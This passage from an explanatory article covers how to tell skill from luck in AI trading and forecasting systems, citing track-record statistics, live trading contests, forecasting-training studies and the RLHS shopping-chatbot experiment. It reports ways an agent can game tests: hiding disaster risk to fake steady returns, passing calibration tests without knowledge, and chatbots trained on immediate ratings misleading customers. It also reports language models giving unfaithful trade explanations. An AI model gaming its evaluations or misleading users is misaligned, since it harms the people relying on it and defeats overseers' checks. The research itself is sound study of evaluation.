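Outsiders can already do more to test the scheduling rule than to test AlphaChip's layouts. Google has released records of Borg workloads from 2011 and 2019, so a researcher could use them to compare the AlphaEvolve rule with other simple rules. This could show whether the rule is better than rules that people have written, but it wouldn't confirm the 0.7%, which depends on Google's current machines and jobs. For AlphaChip, Google could let independent engineers repeat the blind study on recent TPU blocks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the rankings.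 The tool makers would have to agree. Cadence, one of the largest, has let Cheng and colleagues publish the scripts they used to evaluate layouts with its software, so that other licensed users can repeat the tests, which suggests that some tool makers might.

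## Trading records and how long luck can pass for skill

A trader can make money for years through luck alone, and a trader who wants to look skilled can hide the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Trading otherwise seems well suited to judging an AI system by its results. Profit is close to what investors want, and people can count a strategy's gains without understanding it. Outsiders can look up market prices, which they can't do with Google's data-centre records. The counterfactual is also easy to find, because an investor could have put the same money into an index fund, which holds the whole market.

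### How long a record has to be

Investors often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, its average return divided by how much its returns vary:

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average return above that of a safe asset such as government bonds, and σ is the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats bonds by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. If monthly returns are independent, its monthly ratio is 1/√12, or about 0.29.

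An unskilled trader's true ratio is zero, but the measured one will be above zero about half the time. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how long a record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Their *minimum track record length*, in months if the returns are monthly, is

$$\text{MinTRL} = 1 + \left[1 - \gamma_3\, SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\, SR^2\right]\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{SR - SR^*}\right)^2$$

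*SR* is the measured ratio per period, and *SR\** is the ratio it must exceed, which is zero for a test against no skill. For 95% confidence, $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645. The skewness γ₃ is negative when returns include occasional large losses. The kurtosis γ₄ is 3 for a normal distribution (bell curve) and higher when extreme returns are more common.

For normally distributed monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the square bracket is 1.04 and the squared term is 32.5, so the record must last about 35 months. Halving the ratio to 0.5 roughly quadruples the required length, to 132 months, or 11 years.

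Checking the returns more often hardly helps. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) includes tables showing that a Sharpe ratio of 1 still requires 2.7 years of daily returns. Daily measurements helped in the earlier example of Google's scheduling rule because the gain was about a quarter of the daily noise. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, the average daily gain is only about a sixteenth of the daily noise.

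Even 35 months is optimistic, because the formula uses the measured ratio, and a strategy whose true ratio is 1 will have a measured ratio below 1 about half the time. Such a strategy needs more than six years to have an 80% chance of passing the test. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list ignoring this problem among the common errors in using the Sharpe ratio. Beating bonds may also be too easy a test. If the investor's best alternative has a ratio of 0.5, a strategy with a measured ratio of 1 needs more than 11 years to show that it is better.

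Occasional large losses mean it takes even longer to tell skill from luck. López de Prado describes a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns followed a bell curve, we could be 98% confident that its true ratio was above zero. Because its record includes some unusually large losses, the confidence is only 91%, and the fund needs a third year of similar results to pass 95%.

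### Picking the best of a thousand

These figures apply to a single strategy that someone chose before seeing its results. If an investor tries many strategies and keeps the best, that strategy is more likely to have a good record by luck alone.

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measures how far luck typically moves it. The best of 1,000 unskilled strategies will, on average, have a measured ratio about 3.2 standard errors above zero, which over five years is an annual ratio of about 1.45. The table shows how this effect grows with the number of strategies, assuming that they are independent. The last column shows how long a record the best strategy needs, if its measured ratio is 1, for there to be only a 5% chance that any unskilled strategy in the group would do as well.

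| Strategies tried | Average best result without skill | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.0 years |
| 100 | 2.5 | 11.3 years |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 15.8 years |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 20.4 years |

An AI system can generate a thousand trading strategies in less time than a human analyst needs for one, but each still needs five years to build a five-year record. The system can instead test them on past prices, which traders call a *backtest*, but a large enough search will find strategies that fit those prices by luck. Testing 45 independent versions of a strategy with no real edge on five years of data gives a little under a one-half chance that at least one will show a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more, and 45 is a tiny search for a computer. LeCompte, summarising work by Bailey and others, overstates this chance as almost a guarantee.

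In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) offer a correction for the number of strategies tried. An investor needs to know that number to use the correction, but Bailey and López de Prado note that researchers tend to report only their successes. The developer of an AI system could log every candidate automatically, which would make the correction easier to apply than it is with human traders. But many candidates will be near copies, so a thousand may count as far fewer independent tries.

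Another safeguard is to choose the strategy before seeing the data that will judge it. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model develop a strategy for Chinese stocks with feedback from 2022 and 2023 only. The model then commits to one strategy, which the researchers test on 2024. This prevents the model from searching through the 2024 results, but a single year can confirm skill only if the measured ratio is above about 1.65. The public leaderboard also reintroduces selection, because readers will look at the best of many entries.

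The training data of a model released in 2026 may also cover the markets of 2024. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance. The model could therefore do well in a backtest on 2022 by recalling what happened.

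Testing many strategies over the same short period doesn't replace a long record. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) compares 30 machine-generated trading signals with rival signals over 91 days. According to the paper, its own tests on individual signals overstate the evidence, because all 30 were tested in the same market and their returns were related. The 30 signals therefore provide far fewer than 30 independent observations.

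### A perfect record without any skill

Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that an unskilled fund manager can copy a skilled manager's returns deliberately, rather than by luck, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. The unskilled manager does this by selling insurance against rare events and reporting the premiums as profit.

Let $x_t$ be the factor by which the skilled manager beats a safe investment in year *t*, so that $x_t = 1.1$ means a 10% excess return. The mimic can reproduce any series of such factors, as long as none is below 1, with probability

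$$P(\text{success for } T \text{ years}) \ge \frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

The proof uses an option that pays its buyer $1 if a stock index is below a chosen level on a chosen day, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the mimic has $100 million and wants a 10% excess return this year.

1. The mimic chooses the level so that each option sells for 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1 cents, leaving aside interest over the option's short life.
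2. The mimic sells 110 million options and collects $10 million. The fund now has $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the index stays above the level, the fund owes nothing and keeps the $110 million. If the index falls below it, the fund pays out everything and closes.
4. The chance of having to pay is no more than 9.1%. In the standard model of option prices, 9.1 cents reflects the chance of a payout if stocks grew only as fast as safe bonds. Stocks normally grow faster, so the index is less likely to fall that far.
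5. The fund therefore survives the year with a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 90.9%. For the rest of the year, the money can sit in bonds.
6. The mimic repeats the trade every year, and the probabilities multiply.

At 10% a year, the mimic has at least a 62% chance of surviving five years and at least a 39% chance of surviving ten. Foster and Young use slightly different options to extend the proof to managers who have to beat the stock market.

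The minimum track record formula would not catch the mimic. It accounts for occasional large losses only if some are already in the record, and the mimic's fund has none until the one that destroys it. Until then the fund gains the same amount every year, so its measured Sharpe ratio would be enormous. An investor who judged the fund only by its survival would have to wait more than 31 years for the mimic's minimum chance of lasting that long to fall below 5%.

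Foster and Young point out that a manager needn't intend to deceive anyone. Some may believe they have found a reliable source of profit when they are really collecting insurance premiums. An AI system rewarded for steady returns could likewise learn such a strategy, and the strategy would be an exploit even if nothing in the training encouraged deception.

### Why later bonuses and penalties don't help

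Paying the manager's bonus only after ten years does not solve the problem, because if the fund survives, the false profits have compounded and the bonus is much larger. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund with a yearly fee of 2% and a bonus of 20% of the excess return, when bonds pay 5%. After ten years, the mimic's fund has either closed or grown to $352 million, which earns a bonus of $43 million. Their paper gives this as the expected bonus, but the mimic receives it only if the fund survives. The chance of that is 38.6%, so the expected bonus is about $17 million. That is still a lot for adding nothing on average, and the mimic also collects the yearly fees.

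A clawback, which makes managers return past bonuses after a bad result, works only if they still have the money. To guarantee repayment, investors could require a deposit. Suppose they ask for $10 million and will keep it if the fund fails within ten years. A skilled manager could have earned $15.9 million by investing that money personally, and so will refuse unless the fee is higher than that. The mimic has a 61% chance of losing the deposit and a 39% chance of collecting the fee, and so also breaks even at a fee of $15.9 million. The two thresholds are equal for any deposit and any series of returns, so a penalty that keeps out mimics also keeps out skilled managers.

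This argument assumes the mimic cares only about the average outcome. A 61% chance of ruin would deter many people, but Foster and Young reply that a manager could spread the risk over several funds. The assumption also fits an AI system trained to maximise its expected reward better than it fits most people.

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of their work, concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not prevent this gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. Someone who can see that a fund has sold $110 million of insurance doesn't have to wait for the crash to recognize the risk. Inspection can miss the same risk when a manager builds it from less obvious trades, but it uses information that the returns don't contain.

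With an AI trader, investors would have to check the system's positions as well as its explanations. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited 13 language models trading Chinese stocks in real time. They checked whether each model reported its trades faithfully, had evidence for them and kept them consistent with the state of its account. At least one check failed at 73% of the 1,070 points where a model traded, most often the check for evidence. An overseer who relied on these explanations would often misunderstand why a model had traded, although a missing justification doesn't mean that the trade was bad.

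### Making managers compete for their deposits

Lagziel and Lehrer (2016) argue in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* that investors can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone. In their scheme, each manager pays a deposit into a common pool, which the investor later divides according to the managers' results. The deposits that unskilled managers lose compensate the skilled ones for tying up their own money. With the right deposit, only the best managers want to take part. Foster and Young had considered penalties for one manager at a time, so their schemes had no such transfers.

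The scheme requires that no manager can more than double the money in one period. Lagziel and Lehrer consider this a weak restriction because the investor can make the period as short as they like. But someone who buys options can more than double their money in a day, so the investor might have to forbid such trades and inspect the accounts to enforce the ban. The scheme also relies on managers knowing how good they are. A manager who mistakes income from insurance premiums for skill would still pay the deposit. An AI system has no money of its own, so its developer would have to pay instead.

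Lagziel and Lehrer say their result shows what is possible and that they are not recommending the scheme. They compare it to a ten-year bet in which the investor Warren Buffett backed an index fund against five hedge funds chosen by the firm Protégé Partners. When they wrote, with about a year to go, the index fund was up 66% and the hedge funds 22%, and Buffett went on to win.

### Live tests of language models

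The live tests of AI traders in 2025 and 2026 were much shorter. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 for just over two weeks. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished $2,232 ahead and DeepSeek $489 ahead, while the other four lost between $3,081 and $6,267. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money about a week before the end, so they would have looked much better if the contest had stopped then.

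Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in US technology stocks, each with eight models. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The article also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 trading contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, so a developer could point to a success from any of them, but the median model made money in only two.

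Academic tests have lasted somewhat longer. According to Wang, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days. *When Agents Trade* (2025) described the Agent Market Arena when it had been running for two months. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models in three markets and found that most had poor returns and managed risk badly.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record, which covers two systems built by the researchers' own company. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days. In the second, DXAP, users created several hundred agents that traded at live prices, mostly with simulated money, and the published record covers 69 days.

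The table shows the annual Sharpe ratio that a single record of each length would need to rule out luck at 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed returns.

| Test | Length | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, either kind | about two weeks | about 8 |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | about 7 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days | about 4 |
| Agent Market Arena | two months | about 4 |
| DXAP | 69 days | about 4 |

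For comparison, López de Prado calculated ratios for about thirty hedge-fund indices between 2000 and 2011, and the highest was 2.3. None of these live tests ran long enough to identify a trader with a ratio that high. At a measured ratio of 1, the longest test would have had to run about fifteen times as long.

Running thousands of agents at once does less to separate skill from luck when the agents trade alike. All the agents in DX Terminal Pro used the same model, and on 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. The median account lost about half its value, partly because of the contest's rules. Each trade cost 2.3%, and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token.

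The results from DXAP are more informative because Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human retail traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the humans. From early June to late July, the agents lost $217,000 in total, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulated accounts ignored some real trading costs. This is fairly good evidence that these agents, as their users set them up, were poor traders. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because most of the agents used one model and the users' settings largely determined how much they borrowed.

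A backtest can cover more time than a live contest, and researchers can repeat it. Wang ran six small and mid-size models through nearly all of 2020 and 2022 and most of 2026, in 91 runs. The agents saw each headline only after its publication. This precaution changed the result for a simple rule for trading on earnings news, which gained 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date but lost 0.07% when it used the time of publication. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so matching by date let the rule trade on news that wasn't yet public.

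Wang then split each agent's return into the part earned by holding the market, or common types of stock, and *alpha*, the part that might reflect skill at choosing stocks. In the median run, the first part accounted for 78% of the return, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. Two runs of the same model on the same days, differing only in the model's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each would have depended mostly on luck.

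Each run lasted about a year or less, too short for a modest skill to show up, so the lack of significant alpha doesn't prove that the agents had no skill. Wang also scored the individual trades, which gives more data than one running total, much as tests of probability forecasts score many separate predictions. Wang compared each trade with random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average rank was at the 54th percentile, where chance would give the 50th, and Wang judges this no better than luck. If the agents do have an edge, it is probably small and would therefore take longer to confirm than a large one.

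## Forecasts judged by what happened

A forecaster can build a record much faster than a trader by answering hundreds of separate questions in a day, such as whether a bill will pass or a company will meet its sales target. Events later settle each question. AI developers already train models on these delayed outcomes, using each one as the label for its forecast.

Forecasting is also an easier case than the bridge paint. The bill passes or fails whether or not a model forecasts it, so nobody has to use an untested solution to learn the outcome.

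### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the *Brier score*:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

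Honest forecasts score best on average. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% raises the expected score to 0.20.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure calibration error, researchers sort the forecasts into probability bands, often ten, compare the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened, and average the gaps.

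### Training on events that are already over

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model from 2025, to forecast events whose results were already known. The team works at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training data of this kind. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a date between July 2024 and January 2025, and hide all news published after it.
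2. Use the earlier news to write a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled within days or weeks.
3. Give the model only the earlier news and have it reason its way to a probability, four separate times.
4. Have a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the later news and determine whether the event happened. It has no access to the forecasts, and the team drops any question it can't settle with confidence.
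5. Reward each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.
6. Adjust the model so that reasoning like that behind the better forecasts of the four becomes more likely.

Training on a single outcome can reward the worse forecast. If an event with a 60% chance happens, this training favours an overconfident forecast of 95% over an accurate one of 60%. But it penalises the overconfident forecast heavily whenever such an event doesn't happen, so the error tends to average out over the 5,120 training questions.

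Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 500 more questions generated the same way and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
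| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training cut the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size.

These are large gains, but the untrained model was a weak starting point that barely beat a constant answer of 50%. Its forecasts on Metaculus missed the observed frequencies by about 22 percentage points on average. Correcting that gap alone would account for roughly 0.05 of the 0.07 improvement in its Brier score. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning how confident to be, rather than getting better at predicting which events would happen.

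Turtel and colleagues did not compare training with a simple correction of this kind, or with a constant forecast set to how often such events happen. If a quarter of the questions had resolved "yes", answering 25% every time would have scored 0.188.

### Why the answers have to stay hidden

Past events have known outcomes, so a team can train on months of them in one run without waiting. But the method fails if the answers leak. The model might remember an event from its original training, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Wang's test, or a misdated article might reveal the result. The model would then score well on old questions and badly on new ones. To prevent leaks, Turtel and colleagues used only events settled after the model's knowledge cutoff and excluded articles without a clear publication time.

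This requirement also limits how long a delay the method can avoid. To train on ten-year outcomes without waiting, developers would need a model that knew nothing of the past ten years. Past events also can't provide a label for a new solution, such as a paint that nobody has yet used on a bridge.

### Waiting until tomorrow evening

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forecast real events whose outcomes are still unknown, with a lag of only about a day. At eight each evening, the system releases 500 questions that events should settle the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will peak at 84 to 85°F. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores the searches, reasoning and answers. The next evening, the system looks up the results, fills in the rewards and updates the model. The reward is the negative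 of the Brier score for each question.

Because the events haven't happened yet, there is no later news to leak. The model can also learn what to search for, whereas the model in *Future-as-Label* received a fixed set of articles.

Even with a one-day lag, the system could not find the results of 35.65% of the questions on time over five days, because sources published late or organisers postponed or cancelled events. Waiting one more evening cut this to 20%, but Han and colleagues discarded the late questions to keep to the daily schedule. That could bias the training if late results differ from punctual ones, for instance if agencies are slower to publish bad news.

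The team trained three small models for eight days. They tested each day's saved version on the same new questions, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved with training. On a separate test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, one model rose from 13.6 to 34.5 out of 100 and another from 0 to 43.7, but the third fell from 55.0 to 52.1. The model that started at 0 had mostly failed to follow the required answer format, so some of its gain did not reflect better forecasting.

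This second test covered a single day and used questions chosen for being relatively simple. When Han and colleagues ran six leading models on the full benchmark for four days, all six did much worse on the third day, so one day is too little to judge by.

### Replaying several weeks

By replaying past events, researchers can see how an agent behaves over a longer period without waiting for it to pass. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) feeds agents weeks of real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. The data start in March 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoff. Across eight tasks, the agents decide when to check for news and when to act. The researchers don't retrain the underlying models.

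Jin and colleagues could replay the same weeks, so they ran each set-up three to six times. On every task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or the method of waking the agent. A company that watched one agent for one month could easily mistake a lucky run for a good system.

In the forecasting task, agents that ran on recurring schedules had the most chances to update their forecasts, and this made their forecasts worse. They kept moving them towards 0% or 100%, which led to many confident mistakes.

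Other tasks let agents see how their earlier choices turned out. In one, agents had to pick Reddit posts that would become popular, and the results were known within hours. Jin and colleagues ran three copies of an agent and each day accepted only the choices of the copy with the best record so far. This raised the average score in all six comparisons. In one set-up with GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 43.3 to 49.2 out of 100.

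Early results were useful there because bad copies tended to stay bad. One run that checked Reddit only every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that checked every six. Selecting copies by early results did not consistently help agents that had to spot important news before a betting market reacted, a task where early failures were less obvious. This kind of selection works when the differences between candidates are large and lasting, which is seldom true of trading strategies.

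### How to pass a test without knowing anything

Whether a long record of good forecasts proves that the forecaster knows something about the events depends on how the forecasts were tested.

Suppose a tester checks only that a forecaster's average probability of rain matches the share of rainy days. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a rule that passes in any climate. The forecaster starts at 50%, then forecasts 100% if past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% if they have been too high. After the first day, the rule always predicts with certainty that tomorrow will be like today. The sum of the forecast probabilities never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy days.

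This rule would fail a full calibration test, because rain would not follow every forecast of 100%. But Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration, whatever the weather, by choosing some of the forecasts at random. *Calibeating* calls this result classic and surprising.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem is not limited to calibration tests. If a test compares forecasts with outcomes, and a true expert who knows the real probabilities passes it at least 95% of the time, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the outcomes are. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests with no fixed end date.

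In symbols, let $f$ be a complete forecasting theory, which gives a probability for the next event after any possible history. Let $T(f)$ be the set of histories that would make the test reject it. If a true expert fails with probability at most ε whatever the truth is, so that $P^f(T(f)) \le \varepsilon$ for every $f$, then for any small δ there is a random way ζ of choosing a theory such that

$$\zeta(\{f : s \in T(f)\}) \le \varepsilon + \delta \quad \text{for every history } s$$

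The proof imagines a game between the forecaster and Nature:

1. Nature chooses the sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster chooses a theory. The forecaster wins if the theory passes the test.
2. Suppose Nature has to go first and reveal the probabilities it will use. The forecaster can copy them and is then a true expert, who wins at least 95% of the time.
3. The minimax theorem states that, in a game like this one, going first costs a player essentially nothing if that player can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows the plan.
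4. The forecaster can therefore also go first, with a random mixture of theories that wins almost 95% of the time against anything Nature does. This mixture depends on the test and not on the weather.

Shmaya extended the result to practically any test of this kind on an endless sequence of outcomes, so more data doesn't help the tester. However, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that the proofs don't show a forecaster how to find the winning mixture. For a complicated test, finding it could be very hard.

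### What the result assumes, and ways round it

To find a strategy that passes, the forecaster has to know the test, or at least the odds of the tester picking each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy can pass all such tests at once, so an unpredictable tester has an advantage. Keeping a test secret is probably harder when developers train an AI model against it, because the rewards reveal information about the test.

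The result also requires a test that is fair to every true expert, whatever process produces the events. A tester who knows something about that process can sometimes do better. Sandroni and Shmaya show that when the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias, a test can separate true experts from false ones given an infinite record, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass on any finite record.

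Penalizing forecasters who fail such a test has a similar weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni find that any such contract acceptable to every informed forecaster is also acceptable to an ignorant one, much as Foster and Young found for fund managers. However, *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) concludes that a tester can set terms that deter frauds if real experts can gather information after signing. The chance to learn makes the contract worth more to real experts in exactly the cases where they would otherwise be most reluctant to sign.

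A tester can also get around the theorem by demanding the whole theory in advance instead of just the next forecast. The theory includes predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after", and the tester can reject it partly for what it predicts about events that haven't happened. The minimax proof then fails because it relies on a continuity condition that holds only when the test ignores such predictions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that a true expert is likely to pass and an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. The test has no limit on how long it might take to expose a fraud.

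Few people could meet such a demand, because a full theory of rain over 30 days contains more than a billion conditional probabilities. An AI model could supply any one of them if the tester gave it invented histories and blocked its access to the live web. This use of AI is an inference from the theorem, and the 2009 test was not designed with AI in mind.

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, takes a different approach, in which the tester forecasts too. The tester starts with beliefs about what might be producing the events, updates them after each outcome, and compares the two sets of forecasts:

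$$S_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened on day *s*, and $q_s$ is the tester's. The logarithm of $S_t$ is the forecaster's total log score minus the tester's. Turtel and colleagues used the log score as a reward. To pass, the forecaster must end up with $S_t$ above 1 and keep disagreeing with the tester by a meaningful amount.

Suppose the tester always says 50% and a bluffer always says 80%. Each rainy day multiplies $S_t$ by 1.6 and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4. If it rains half the time, each pair of one rainy and one dry day multiplies $S_t$ by 0.64, so it shrinks towards zero. If the chance of rain really is 80%, eight rainy days out of ten raise it to about 6.9. A bluffer has to keep disagreeing with the tester, so they can't get ahead by luck and then copy the tester's forecasts.

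An ignorant forecaster passes this test with probability zero, according to the tester's own beliefs. A true expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the right probabilities without help and so hardly needs an expert. But both results hold only in the long run, and the test is useful only if the tester considers a wide enough range of processes possible. A tester who considers only two processes possible will quickly learn which is right, so the test will fail true experts too. Any other test that reliably passed true experts in this case would also pass an ignorant forecaster about half the time, because the forecaster could guess one of the two processes. Stewart avoids the impossibility theorem by letting true experts fail under some processes.

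### Knowledge still improves the score

The theorem is about passing or failing, and it doesn't make informed and ignorant forecasters equal. If the true probability is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the forecaster gives the true probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart has an average score of 0.09, while one who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but averages 0.25.

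A tester can't turn this into a fair pass mark, because the best score a forecaster can expect depends on how predictable the events are. A limit of 0.15 would reject the bluffer, but also an expert on fair coin tosses, who can't expect to do better than 0.25. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing forecasters on the same questions, as Turtel and colleagues did. The Brier scores they report are therefore better evidence of forecasting skill than the calibration errors, though a comparison shows only that one forecaster is better than the other.

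These theorems concern probabilities for events the forecaster doesn't affect. They don't cover AI solutions in general, because a drug or a program helps cause the outcome people judge it by. We can reasonably infer by analogy that overseers should worry about a system that knows exactly how they will test it, but the minimax proof doesn't establish this.

### Forecasts that change the event

Turtel and colleagues assume that events turn out the same way whatever the model predicts. This assumption holds for past events and for replays whose data are already fixed, but it can fail once people act on the forecasts. A trusted forecast that a bank will collapse may lead customers to withdraw their money, and a flood warning may lead a city to raise its barriers.

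Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if a model publishes a forecast of 10%, a 50% chance if the forecast is 50%, and a 90% chance if it is 90%. All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.25 for the 50% forecast. A model trained on this score would have a reason to avoid the 50% forecast, because it makes the outcome harder to predict, but no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, even though the bank is much more likely to survive if the model publishes 10%. Developers can remove the incentive to influence the outcome during training by keeping the forecasts private until the outcome is known, but then the bank's customers can't act on them in time.

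## Simulated outcomes in place of waiting

People often learn whether an AI system's advice was good only much later, usually after they have rated how helpful it was. Companies commonly train assistants on such ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred. Ratings are called *foresight feedback* when people give them before knowing the consequences, and *hindsight feedback* when people give them after seeing real or simulated consequences.

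When people rate advice before seeing its results, an assistant can get good ratings by making them too optimistic. Waiting for the real consequences would remove that incentive, but it would slow training and let people come to harm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and how it turns out, and the advice is rated only afterwards.

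### A chatbot that sells televisions

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, using a table of their features that the customer can't see. A second language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two stores and says which service it preferred. With foresight feedback, it answers right after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, it first buys a product and learns whether it has the feature it needed. Liang and colleagues trained small models from 2023 and 2024 on 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

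They measured how well the customer really did with a score they call true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the customer's need} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one conversation, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both have it. Option B costs $1,010, but the table doesn't list its resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to be 8K. The chatbot trained on foresight feedback told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K television, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

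The table shows the average results for Llama-2-7B, with the customer's ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on foresight feedback, ratings rose while true utility fell. A final utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, because every other result scores zero or more. Those customers would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback raised utility to a modest 0.18, but up to 41% of purchases could still have been unsuitable.

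The ratings were also much lower with hindsight feedback, about 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.9. A company that chose between the two chatbots by their ratings would have picked the one that misled most of its customers.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. Foresight feedback raised immediate satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility. Training only on shopping also affected the models' truthfulness on other tasks. On one set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on foresight feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

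### Two hundred human shoppers

So far, a language model had played every customer. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave each a shopping task with a fixed requirement, and randomly assigned them to one of the two chatbots. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their product met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then return it.

| Average result | Foresight chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
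|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so the participants couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot was misleading them. The differences in the later measures were large, and random assignment makes confounding unlikely. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, but the hindsight chatbot's advantage was consistent across them.

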